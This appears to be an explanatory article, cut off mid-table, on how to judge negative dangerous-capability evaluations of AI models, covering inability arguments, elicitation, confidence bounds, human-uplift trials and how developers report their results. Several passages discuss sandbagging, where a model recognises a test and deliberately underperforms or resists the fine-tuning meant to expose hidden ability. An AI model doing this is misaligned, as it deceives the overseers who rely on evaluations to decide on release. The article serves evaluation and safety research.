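# Contesting negative safety evaluations: when a finding that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability needs challenge

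## What a negative capability result is and what it is used to claim

Developers of large AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. A result is *negative* when the model does not show the ability being tested. Developers often cite negative results as a reason to release a model, or to release it without their strictest protections.

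Most of the tests are meant to show whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A developer or regulator sets the threshold in advance. A threshold for biology might be the ability to give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen. Testing that directly would require running something close to a weapons programme, so testers use safer stand-in tasks and infer from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.

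That reasoning forms part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Several older industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. It counts a case as successful if the estimated probability that the system causes a catastrophe while in use is below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%. The paper sorts the available arguments into four kinds, which it illustrates with reasons to think a robber will not steal a diamond: he is an infant who cannot walk (inability), he is in jail (control), he simply does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches that the diamond is safe (deference).

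Negative results are used to support an *inability argument*, the part of a safety case which claims that the model could not cause the harm even if nothing stopped it from trying.

### From a failed test to a safe model

In a hypothetical case, a developer fears that its new model could coach an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. Specialists write 100 problems that each describe a failed laboratory procedure, and the model has to find what went wrong. Practising biologists solve about 60. Before the test, the developer decides to treat a score of 40 or more as a warning. The model solves 12, and the developer states in the release documents that the model poses no significant biological risk.

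Four different claims lie between the score and that sentence:

1. The model failed these tasks.
2. The model cannot do tasks of this kind.
3. The model is below the threshold.
4. The model is safe.

All of these claims except the observed failure are inferences. They are easy to miss because each sounds like a paraphrase of the line above it.

Clymer and colleagues break the standard inability argument into six premises. Comparing these with the virus example shows which claim each premise supports.

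| What the developer must show | In the virus example | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A red team (experts who play the attacker) has identified strategies for causing the harm | The team has worked out how a beginner might use the model and has settled on step-by-step coaching | Below the threshold |
| A model that fails the "proxy tasks", the safe stand-ins, could not carry out those strategies | Nobody could coach a beginner without being able to diagnose failed procedures | Below the threshold |
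| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning extra training on them | The score stays low after training on worked solutions | Cannot do such tasks |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability | The same training would have revealed the skill if the model had it | Cannot do such tasks |
| The model will remain incapable while it is in use | New tools, new documents or further training will not lift the score | Below the threshold, for the whole period of release |
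| The red team is good enough, compared with users and the model itself, at finding strategies | No attacker will think of something much better than coaching | Below the threshold |

A developer can conclude that a model "cannot" do something, rather than that it "failed", only if the developer tried hard enough to get it to succeed. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it includes the prompting, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning used to bring out a model's best performance. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it, for instance, run code and try again. A model that solves 12 problems from a bare question might solve 45 with a search tool and several attempts. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. And 100 problems are only a sample, so a careful tester would report both the score and an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate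 consistent with the data.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers check for hidden ability by doing the tasks themselves and fine-tuning the model on their demonstrations. If the model still fails, they count that as strong evidence of inability, at least for the ways of solving the task that the demonstrations cover. They acknowledge that the method could mislead if the model can succeed by a route that no demonstration contains, the training run goes wrong, the examples are too few or too alike, or a sufficiently advanced model resists the training. They add that researchers do not yet understand well when the method's assumptions hold.

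The threshold claim also depends on how the stand-in task relates to the real capability, and the stand-ins can be very modest. *Safety Cases* gives the example of scoring above 50% on a set of relevant questions for terrorists who want a bioweapon, and of setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, for a model that survives on the internet and accumulates money. Failure at such a task rules out the strategy only if the strategy requires the skill tested. A model that cannot open an account is unlikely to be able to run a business. The inference is weaker in the virus example, because a model that is bad at diagnosing written problems might still greatly help someone who sends it photographs, or might be useful to an attacker for planning the project.

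The pass mark is also a judgement. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that its own staff had solved. The company thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score 85%. How reassuring the 29-point gap is depends on the 85% figure, which rests on the company's view of its own work. The example also shows that a model can score well above zero and still get a negative result.

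A model below a capability threshold can still be unsafe, because safety covers far more than any threshold does. For example, a model that is useless to someone growing a virus may be excellent at breaking into hospitals' computers. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that developers first list every outcome they consider unacceptable, including those that several AI systems could cause together, and then argue that their systems won't cause any of them. A model above a threshold, in turn, may still be safe enough to release if monitoring and access limits work.

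### What failing a test can rule out

The virus problems are a *rule-out evaluation*, a test meant to show that a model lacks a capability if the model fails it. Passing would not by itself show that the model is dangerous. A beginner might not know what to ask, might lack the manual skill or proper laboratory needed to carry out a correct answer, and would still have to organise the rest of an attack.

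Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company's tests could not rule out that the model gave the kind of weapons help for which company policy required a stricter tier of protection, "ASL-3". Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it released Opus 4 under those protections because it could no longer argue that the model was safe without them.

Some people think the main flaw in these tests is that a failure is more informative than a pass. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but a pass is so hard to interpret that developers respond by writing harder and harder tests. A very capable model could then pass every test and decision-makers might still disagree about whether the results justify expensive measures. These critics want tests realistic enough that a pass would settle that question. One candidate is a trial in which untrained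 volunteers try to make a harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI model and half with only the internet.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but when a model fails, they see no principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of it. Their main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the cases. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

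The 5% was far below what the model could do, which proves that testers can badly underestimate a capability. This is one benchmark and one model, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

The two positions are closer when the worry is misuse by people with limited skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess this risk, because the only abilities that matter are those that humans can draw out of the model. Testers have to be better at this than attackers, and they probably are when the attackers are amateurs. It helps if testers have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), and testers may never have an advantage over a state with specialists and money. The disagreement here is therefore about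 practice. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that the evaluations of their day overlooked important routes to harm or drew out too little ability, whereas people with the more hopeful view more or less accept that a model that fails an easy test lacks the capability.

If an autonomous model pursues aims of its own, the relevant ceiling is what the model can do, which may be much higher than the best that human testers can get out of it. Such a model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning would not reliably reveal the hidden capability, since people can write demonstrations only of skills that people have. The argument for trusting easy tests is drawn from cases about laypeople and laboratories, and it does not address this problem. Clymer and colleagues, who defend inability arguments, concede much of this. They rate the maximum strength of such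 arguments as strong but their scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work by economic value would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

Making tests more realistic also has a drawback. If a model fails a simplified exercise, it is presumably far from managing the real task, and Clymer and colleagues call that distance a margin of safety. A realistic test removes the doubt about whether the exercise represents the real task, but a model can fail it narrowly, and a better tool released soon afterward may be enough for it to pass. Making tests harder therefore makes a pass more informative but a failure less so. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that even easy tests always provide a margin, because a model that barely fails every component of a task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

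Each side is right about a different set of models. For a weak model and an unskilled attacker, failure on an easy test is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The "no upper bound" objection is too strict here, because a safety case has to show that catastrophe is unlikely, not impossible. But as models improve, they start passing easy tests. The remaining negative results come from hard tests, where the margin is small, and concern skilled attackers or the model itself, over which testers have the least advantage.

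### Two thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

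Both verdicts are less clear-cut than their labels suggest. Anthropic bases its CB-1 verdict on Opus 5.5 being broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" treated as over the threshold. It wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent model, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. Anthropic therefore assumes the CB-1 capability is present because it cannot rule it out.

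The CB-2 verdict is the negative result. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and experts who probed it found that it had not overcome the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below the threshold. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot substitute for scarce human experts, which is a claim about a threshold and goes well beyond the observed failings.

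The CB-2 threshold itself has changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, the threshold once depended on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The later wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could meet the old threshold and fall below the new one without any change in its capabilities.

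Anthropic does not claim that Opus 5.5 is safe in biology without safeguards. It released the model with expanded safeguards, which restrict even some biology research that has legitimate uses. Its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the same two verdicts but a narrower set of safeguards. Two models can therefore both be "CB-1 but not CB-2" and differ enough in danger for their developer to protect them differently. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

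METR (2026), an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks to study whether the model might dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own verdict that the model stays below its threshold for AI research. Nobody had asked METR to argue that Anthropic was wrong, and METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Its summary concerns AI research, so it offers no check on the CB-2 finding.

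Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against an AI system, alongside the developer's safety case. Usually a developer writes the safety case and an evaluator assesses it. Citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Clymer and colleagues warn that such arguments often leave out important considerations, which the assessor then fails to notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases for a similar reason, but Clymer and colleagues would keep both. The two sides would answer each other over several rounds, and regulators would fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

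It is an open question who, if anyone, should argue against a negative result, meaning a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. One option is to appoint an adversarial advocate, a person or team assigned to argue that the capability is present or that the evidence for its absence is inadequate. But such people are scarce, the work takes time, and many negative results concern models that nobody seriously suspects of having the capability.

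## Calculating how much a clean result supports

The simplest negative result is a clean one, in which the model attempts something a number of times and never succeeds. A model can produce this result even if its success rate is above zero. For example, a model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts will fail 60 times in a row about three times out of four. Anyone thinking of challenging a clean result should first calculate which success rates it makes implausible and which it leaves open, because the calculation takes almost no effort.

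### The upper bound from zero successes

Suppose the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing all n times is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

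Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of why seeing no adverse events does not show that the risk is zero.

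For 60 failed attempts, the bound on the success rate is 4.9%. How reassuring that is depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.951^100, or about 99%. The model is then nearly as useful as a reliable one if the user loses nothing by failing and can recognise a success, but it may be of little use if every attempt takes a month of laboratory work.

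Lower bounds require many more clean attempts. It takes 59 to get below 5%, 299 to get below 1% and 2,995 to get below 1 in 1,000. The last figure appears in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. Its conditions also apply to capability tests. Testers must fix the number of attempts before they see any outcomes, and trials with a shared origin, such as prompts adapted from one another, may not be independent. Testers who always use the formula at 95% confidence will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty, but this doesn't make it 95% likely that a particular model's true rate is below its bound. Calculating that probability would also require a judgment about the model from before the test.

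Higher confidence requires still more attempts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses 99% confidence and requires 44, 90, 228 or 459 attempts without a success to bound the success rate at 10%, 5%, 2% or 1%. It also gives a second reason to run more attempts, which is that they may produce a success. If the true success rate is 1%, 96 attempts have a 62% chance of producing at least one.

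### What counts as one attempt

Now suppose the 60 attempts were five tries at each of 12 tasks. A model that fails a task on the first try will often fail the next four for the same reason, so the later tries add little evidence. It is sounder to say the model solved 0 of 12 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 22%.

These figures are bounds on different quantities. The model could be able to solve as many as 22% of all the tasks that the testers might have drawn from the same source, given five tries at each. The 4.9% can still be a valid bound on the model's average success rate across the 12 tasks tested, provided that repeated tries at a task are independent. An attacker is unlikely to need one of those 12 tasks, so a safety claim usually needs the 22% bound.

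When trials are partly correlated, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for clustering that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With five tries per task, 60 trials are equivalent to 60 independent trials if ρ is 0, 12 if ρ is 1, and 20 if ρ is 0.5, which gives a bound of about 14%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and asks testers to publish the exact bound on the raw count alongside a bound from a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

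Neither method makes it possible to estimate the correlation ρ from a clean result. Testers estimate ρ from how successes cluster, and a clean result has none. They have to use a value estimated from a more capable model that solved some of the tasks, or assume a pessimistic one.

Published documents often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Treated as a rate per prompt, this gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would care about. The card does mention that about half the samples for one of the four prompts were harmful, which shows that harmful responses were clustered by prompt.

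The choice of unit matters even more when people do the testing. An expert may spend a day sending a model 100 messages, each responding to the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial would need a different expert, or at least a fresh start that carries nothing over from the first. Counting each message as a trial would inflate n a hundredfold, and Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse the formulas in their own favour.

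On long tasks, complete successes are so rare that testers split the task into milestones and run the model a few times at each one from a prepared starting state. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On a four-milestone task, both models failed all ten runs at every milestone, and the researchers estimated that a complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success.

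*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the same 40 zeros imply about someone who keeps trying, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of managing this in B attempts is roughly B × p^4, where p is the success rate at each milestone and is small. If the model keeps its progress, it needs four successes at any point, and the chance is roughly (B × p)^4/24, which grows far faster with B. At 97.5% confidence, the zeros imply that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if progress is kept. Ten attempts is a very short campaign, and anyone who can save a file or keep a cell culture alive overnight keeps some progress.

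Even these figures hold only if the success rate in real use, after any history of earlier attempts, is never higher than the rate from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the audit does not test it. It can fail if a hidden factor, such as the user's skill, determines whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If that factor is favourable 5% of the time, separate tests of two milestones will each find a 5% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives 0.25%, but the real chance of completing both milestones is 5%.

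### Thresholds, early stopping and several capabilities

A developer usually cares whether a model's success rate is below a particular safety threshold, p0. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn the claim of absence into a one-sided hypothesis test. The test presumes that the success rate is at or above p0, and the developer may reject that presumption only if a count of successes as low as the one observed would be improbable at p0.

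With p0 at 5% and the usual 5% error rate, 59 attempts without a success are enough to clear a model. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 93 attempts in total. A test can also be too small to reliably clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 60 attempts without a success, so a rule that allows no successes would fail it 45% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and their power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given size will give the right result. They applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

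Testers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they check the ordinary bound after every attempt and stop once it is low enough, each check adds another chance of a wrong conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential probability ratio test instead. After each attempt, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be at the threshold rate and at some lower rate, and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities crosses a limit fixed in advance. They report that this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

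That saving is limited. A model at the threshold fails n trials in a row with probability (1 − p0)^n, so any rule that certified a model after fewer than 59 straight failures would wrongly clear a model that succeeds 5% of the time in more than one case in twenty. The saving must therefore be relative to longer fixed tests, such as those that allow for a stray success.

Developers also test for many capabilities at once, and whether they need to correct for this depends on how they will use the results. Suppose a developer runs 60 attempts on each of ten capabilities. If it will make its claim only when all ten results are clean, it needs no correction, because any capability with a true success rate of 5% or more will produce at least one success at least 95% of the time. It does need a correction if it will announce as absent whichever capabilities had clean results. If all ten had a true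 rate of 5%, at least one would have a clean result by luck in more than a third of such test programmes, and the developer would announce it as absent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections for testing several capabilities together, the Bonferroni and the Simes. The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each requires 104 clean attempts instead of 59. Colombi and colleagues give the equivalent bound for M categories as log(M/α)/n, where α is the permitted error rate. They warn against correcting only for the categories that came back empty, because the data determine which categories those are. They also prove that when the list of categories has no limit, no useful data-independent bound can hold in every case. Similarly, a developer can correct for the ten dangerous capabilities it thought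 of, but not for an open-ended list.

### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

A decision-maker usually has an opinion about a model before the tests begin and wants to know how much the tests should change it. Kaur's preprint approaches this with a likelihood ratio. Let q1 be the chance that one trial brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q0 the chance if the model is acceptable. After n clean trials the ratio is

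Λ0 = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The new odds of danger are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ0. If Λ0 is near 1, the decision-maker has learned almost nothing from the test.

Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a dangerous model complies with 0.1% of such requests and an acceptable one with 0.05%. If the tested model complies with none of the 520, Λ0 is 0.77, which lowers a 50% prior probability of danger to about 43%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, Λ0 is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

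How small Λ0 has to be depends on the stakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and O0 the odds of danger before the test. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the new odds are no more than 1/L, and since the new odds are O0 × Λ0, the test has to bring Λ0 down to

τ = 1/(L × O0)

A regulator who considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a τ of 0.01. With the dangerous rate at 1%, that takes 915 clean trials. At 1 in 1,000 it takes 9,204, and at 1 in 10,000 it takes 92,097. If the regulator had started from odds of 1 to 50, τ would be 0.5 and 138 clean trials would be enough at the 1% rate. People who disagree about whether a clean result is good enough may therefore agree on every fact about the test and differ only over the starting odds (O0) or how much worse a wrongful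 release is than a delay (L), and it helps to find this out early.

Kaur also calculates false certification, the chance that a model with a given harm rate gives no harmful answers in a test. A model that complies with 1 request in 1,000 gets through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful answer in 59% of runs. Keeping this chance below 5% at that rate takes the same 2,995 trials as before, but the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has only 2,100 items. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 trials are enough, and seven of the eight suites have more items than that. The 59% is the chance that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes, not the share of passing models that are dangerous, which would again depend on O0.

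The preprint's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, meaning a harmful answer. With 520 trials, Kaur puts the two as equally strong at a harm rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. Above that rate the clean result provides more evidence, and at 1% it provides 1.4 times as much.

The arithmetic is right but supports less than it seems to. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, it should produce about five in 520 trials, and an acceptable model between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either, so it counts in the model's favour. A clean result outweighs it only in the sense that zero is even more reassuring than one. Kaur notes that this holds only when the dangerous model's rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000; below that, a single harmful answer counts against the model. The two results point in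 opposite directions, with the clean result the stronger evidence, only when the rate is between 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

All this rests on Kaur's choice to set the acceptable rate at half the dangerous rate, the size of improvement that Kaur says safety reports most often claim. Putting other ratios into the same formula, with the dangerous rate held at 1%, changes the picture:

| Rate for an acceptable model | Clean trials needed to cut the odds of danger tenfold | Effect of 0 harmful answers in 520 | Effect of 1 harmful answer in 520 |
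|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2,281 | Odds fall by a factor of 1.7 | Odds fall by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.5% (Kaur's ratio) | 458 | Odds fall by a factor of 14 | Odds fall by a factor of 7 |
| 0.01% | 232 | Odds fall by a factor of 177 | Odds fall by a factor of 1.7 |
| 0.001% | 230 | Odds fall by a factor of 185 | Odds rise by a factor of 5 |
| 0 | 230 | Odds fall by a factor of 186 | Danger is certain |

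A ratio of one half suits behaviour that every model slips into occasionally, where the question is whether a new model does so less often, but it suits dangerous capabilities badly. A model that cannot design a pathogen should almost never succeed, which puts it in the bottom rows, where one genuine success outweighs any number of failures. Kaur acknowledges this in a separate calculation, which addresses whether the model can produce the output at all. In that calculation, a reproduced success multiplies the odds of danger by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the finding is a false positive, while a clean result barely changes them. This comparison is more relevant to most claims of inability.

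The other inputs are also uncertain. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them and does not claim that the mathematics is new. The preprint has one author, though anyone can check its formulas with a calculator. Despite these doubts, the formula's most useful lesson still holds, which is that how informative a test is depends on the gap between q1 and q0. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models (q1) and 10% of acceptable ones (q0). A single clean campaign then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with AdvBench-style prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five clean repetitions would cut the odds by less than that single campaign does. To know q1, testers must try the procedure on a positive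 control, a model known to have the capability, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports the result.

### Averages and worst cases

Every figure so far describes an average rate over attempts like the ones tested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when a finite test can support a claim about a larger family of tasks. The conditions differ sharply between average and worst-case claims.

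Averages are the easier case. Suppose a developer wants to know how a model performs on average in each of m settings, such as questions from beginners, questions from experts and questions in other languages. If the settings have nothing in common, the developer has to test each one separately, and the number of trials grows in proportion to m. If the settings overlap enough that one pooled set of questions contains a fair share of what comes up in each, the developer can test on the pool and reweight the results for each setting. Wu and colleagues show that the number of trials then depends mainly on how much the settings overlap and grows only with the logarithm of m.

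The reweighting works only for things the pool contains. As in the virus example, failure on written problems puts no upper bound on what the model can do with photographs. Kaur makes the same point and measures one such gap, finding that prompts in two public benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

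Worst-case claims take the form "the model never does this" or "it does this on at most a handful of inputs". Wu and colleagues prove that testing from the outside cannot generally establish such claims, even for simple programs of limited size. Their proof places the failures in one small block of inputs. For example, a program might accept any 40-digit binary number, of which there are about a trillion, and misbehave on 1,001 consecutive ones. A tester who tries a million inputs has less than one chance in a thousand of hitting the block, and if they miss it, the results are identical to those from a program that never misbehaves.

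The theorem covers every program up to a certain size, but a particular kind of model might be easier to test. Wu and colleagues mention parity functions, which add up a chosen set of binary digits and report whether the total is odd. A wrong parity function errs on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it. Nobody has shown that language models have a structure that makes errors similarly easy to find. A developer with a clean result can say that the model rarely does something on inputs like those tested, but needs other evidence to say that no input will make the model do it.

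The difficulty of the tests matters as well as their number. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyses a set of tests ordered from mild to severe, in which the most severe test a model passes is used to estimate how dangerous it is. Testers are less likely to miss a model that has crossed a threshold if they add sensitive tests between the threshold and the model's true level. When the model has only just crossed, hardly any tests lie in that interval, so testers will probably miss the crossing. The analysis is theoretical and treats danger as a single scale, which real capabilities don't follow, but it gives a reason to be most cautious about clean results from models already thought to be near a threshold.

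### How developers report their zeros

These calculations need a count, a unit and a rule for what was sampled. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) includes a small audit of whether developers supply them. Singh looked at documents from eight developers, dated January 2025 to August 2026, and picked one claim from each developer that had a suitable document. Three of the claims included a count. The last column below applies the 95% formula to those three, treating the reported units as independent.

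| Model | Reported result | What the count refers to | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Complete runs at one task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering tasks, each scored on 30 attempts | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts works | 21% |

The bounds are not comparable, because OpenAI's 26% is a bound on the success rate in further runs of the same task, while the other two are for further tasks of the same sort. A model that fails four tasks might still be able to solve half of all such tasks, although 30 failed attempts at each make it unlikely that it could easily solve those four.

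For Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, the claims that Singh selected had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini but gave no count or rounding rule, so the figure might have been rounded down from a small number of events. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. We can't tell from the audit how common the problem is, because Singh deliberately looked for the earliest document with a zero or near-zero result, and a developer that omits a denominator in one place may give it in another. However, a separate preliminary review by Kaur found a similar problem in nine public disclosures by leading developers. Only one result included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none included the information about clustering needed to interpret it.

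Both reviews describe a fault that the developer can easily fix, because it already has the numbers. A reviewer who is told "the model did not succeed" can ask how many attempts it made, on how many tasks, and who set those numbers and when.

### Trials that compare people with and without the model

Some negative results come from comparing two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to have internet access only and 77 to have internet access and the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges). Participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from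 its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.76). A reader could easily take this to mean that the models gave no help.

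The P value can't support that reading. It is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI makes no difference. A large value means that the data are consistent with no effect, but with only nine successes in total, they are also consistent with large effects in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A standard power calculation suggests that a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. With 76 or 77 people in each group, Hong and colleagues were more likely to miss a doubling than to detect it, and they acknowledge that low completion rates limited the trial's power.

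Other measures in the same trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI (P = 0.059). When the tasks were split into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Fitting a simple curve to the published interval suggests about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles success on such a task.

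This combined estimate calls for some caution too. Hong and colleagues decided on it after seeing how few people had finished, and it treats quite different tasks as examples of one kind. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each of the three core tasks would be a mistake, because the estimated effect on completing all three in the same statistical model was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Overall, the trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but leaves a moderate one possible, and more capable models have come out since.

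An equivalence margin would have allowed a firmer negative finding. The margin is the largest effect that the decision-maker is prepared to treat as unimportant, and the researchers fix it before the trial. They then presume that AI helps by more than the margin and drop that presumption only if the whole interval lies below it. Hong and colleagues' trial would pass if the margin were a threefold increase, but not if it were twofold or 1.5-fold. This method moves the burden of proof to the developer and prevents a small trial from producing a reassuring result simply because it is small.

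Researchers have to base the margin on a judgement about harm. It might reasonably be tighter if many people are likely to try, or if one success would be a catastrophe. When success is rare, a tight margin requires many participants. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded without it, researchers would need roughly 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, and over 1,000 to rule out a rise of one half. If they measured cell culture instead, where more than half the control group succeeded, about 60 in each group would be enough for the tighter margin. They would then have to argue that help with growing cells is a good guide to help with making a virus.

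## Checking that the test could have found the capability

A tester can run thousands of attempts and still miss a capability if something about the test would stop any model from succeeding. The sample-size calculations assume that every attempt gives a capable model a new chance to succeed. A broken tool or a badly worded instruction spoils every attempt, so running more repeats the error.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test has a flaw like this, and that in a sound test a capable model succeeds on 5% of attempts and an incapable one never succeeds. Sixty failures in a row then cut the odds that the model is capable by a factor of 4.2. More attempts cannot raise that factor above 5, because even a capable model fails every attempt on a flawed test. Halving the chance of a flaw helps more than any number of extra attempts, since it raises the factor to 7 with only the original 60.

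Kaur argues that an observed rate of harm always depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers sampled the trials, as well as on the model itself. Seven checks cover most of what can go wrong. Each guards against a different kind of *false negative*, a negative result for a model that does have the capability.

| Check | What testers may miss without it | How the failure shows |
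|---|---|---|
| Best available scaffolding and tools | The model has the skill but no means of using it, such as a way to run code | The score jumps when testers add a tool or reword the instructions |
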